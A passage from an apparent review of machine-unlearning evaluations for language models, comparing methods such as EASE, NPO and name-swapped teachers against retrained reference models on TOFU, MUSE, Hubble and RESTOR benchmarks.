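| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 22.0 | 30.1 |
| EASE, weights set for each dataset | 13.1 | 32.3 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
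| EASE, same weights everywhere | 22.7 | 40.7 | 16.3 | 14.7 |

On news, EASE nearly matched the retain model's knowledge score. On the Harry Potter books it scored 6.0, far below the target of 30.3. By the paper's own definition of unlearning, EASE removed much more than the books had contributed, though the paper calls the low score favorable. A likely reason is the weights used for the books, a β⁻ of 0.9 and a β⁺ of only 0.3, which made EASE subtract a lot and restore little. With equal weights, it came closer to the retain model on three of the four scores. Without a retain model, a developer would have no direct way to tell which weights were better.

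A further test used questions about a forgotten author and a retained author at once. For the part of one question about which award the invented writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti received and for which book, the correct answer is the Prix Goncourt for *Promise by the Seine*. The retain model's answer was a vague statement that he was associated with several French-language awards, while EASE's answer gave a made-up "Mediterranean Fiction Prize" and a made-up book. Over 232 such questions, the overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.282 for the retain model, 0.245 for EASE and 0.315 for ULD. Cong and colleagues present EASE's lower score as 22% less leakage than ULD's, but it is about as far below the retain model's score as ULD's is above it.

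### When unlearning should bring back a correct answer

Most tests use a forget set of true facts, but Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, used false ones. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing errors, such as the claim that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. They then continued training a pretrained model on these passages, and many of its answers became wrong.

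The reference is the model from before this extra training. It was not trained on the false passages, and no retraining is needed because it already exists. It answers "South Africa" when asked where Mandela was born, which it learned from other documents. An unlearned model should return to that answer. Refusing to answer or naming a third country would remove the false fact without matching the reference.

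Rezaei and colleagues gave the unlearning methods the false passages but not the correct facts. Gradient ascent and a related method based on KL divergence removed the false answers but had difficulty restoring the true ones. NPO restored most of them. These methods had scored about the same on earlier benchmarks, which measured only forgetting and general ability. Recovery was more likely when the original model had been confident of the fact, and less successful when the false statements were mixed with unrelated text.

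NPO's success suggests that the extra training had covered up the correct facts without erasing them. False documents scattered through pretraining might do more lasting damage, because the model could learn the error before it learned the truth. No saved copy of the model could then serve as the reference without retraining, because a copy from before the first false document would lack everything the model learned afterwards.

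### What the estimates assume

The methods differ in how they treat hints in a name, facts in the remaining documents, and post-training:

| Estimate | Hints in the name | Facts in remaining documents | Post-training | Comparison with a model that never saw the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic predictions | Changes them along with the name | Ignores many of them | Same as the original model | None at first; mixed results on MUSE |
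| Name-swapped teacher | Discards them for people, keeps them for book titles | Ignores those about the person | Same as the original model, with more abstention if it averages many names | Good match on TOFU, best with one name |
| Unseen text | Includes them on average | Includes them only if the unseen facts are as widely repeated | Same as the original model | Close on most Hubble tests |
| Paired pretraining | Includes them | Includes them | None in Hubble | Is such a model |
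| Predictive correction (EASE) | Includes them if the neighbors have similar names | Includes them if the neighbors contain them | Same as the original model, then corrected | Close on TOFU, too low on the MUSE books |
| Model from before the documents (RESTOR) | Includes them | Includes them if it learned them earlier | None in RESTOR | Is such a model |

Name-swapping works better for Kerek than for Challenger, provided that the replacement names are Hungarian. The method ignores what a model would learn from other pages, which does no harm for Kerek because no other page mentions her. After one newspaper report on the Challenger disaster is removed, the never-trained model still gives the right time of the breakup, but a teacher given text about an invented shuttle can only guess. The teacher's answers are closer to those of a model retrained without any mention of Challenger, so a developer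 who uses this method also chooses the widest forget set. The method would also give the wrong answer in the RESTOR experiment, because the teacher would give another person's birthplace instead of restoring Mandela's.

Estimates that start from the original model have the advantage that they can include abstention without extra work. If post-training has taught the model to decline questions about unfamiliar people, it will also tend to decline when a made-up name replaces Kerek's. But none of the comparisons with retrained models tested this. Hubble and RESTOR used models without post-training, and TOFU's fine-tuning data contain no examples of abstention. The estimate therefore has the least evidence for how often a never-trained assistant would say "I don't know".
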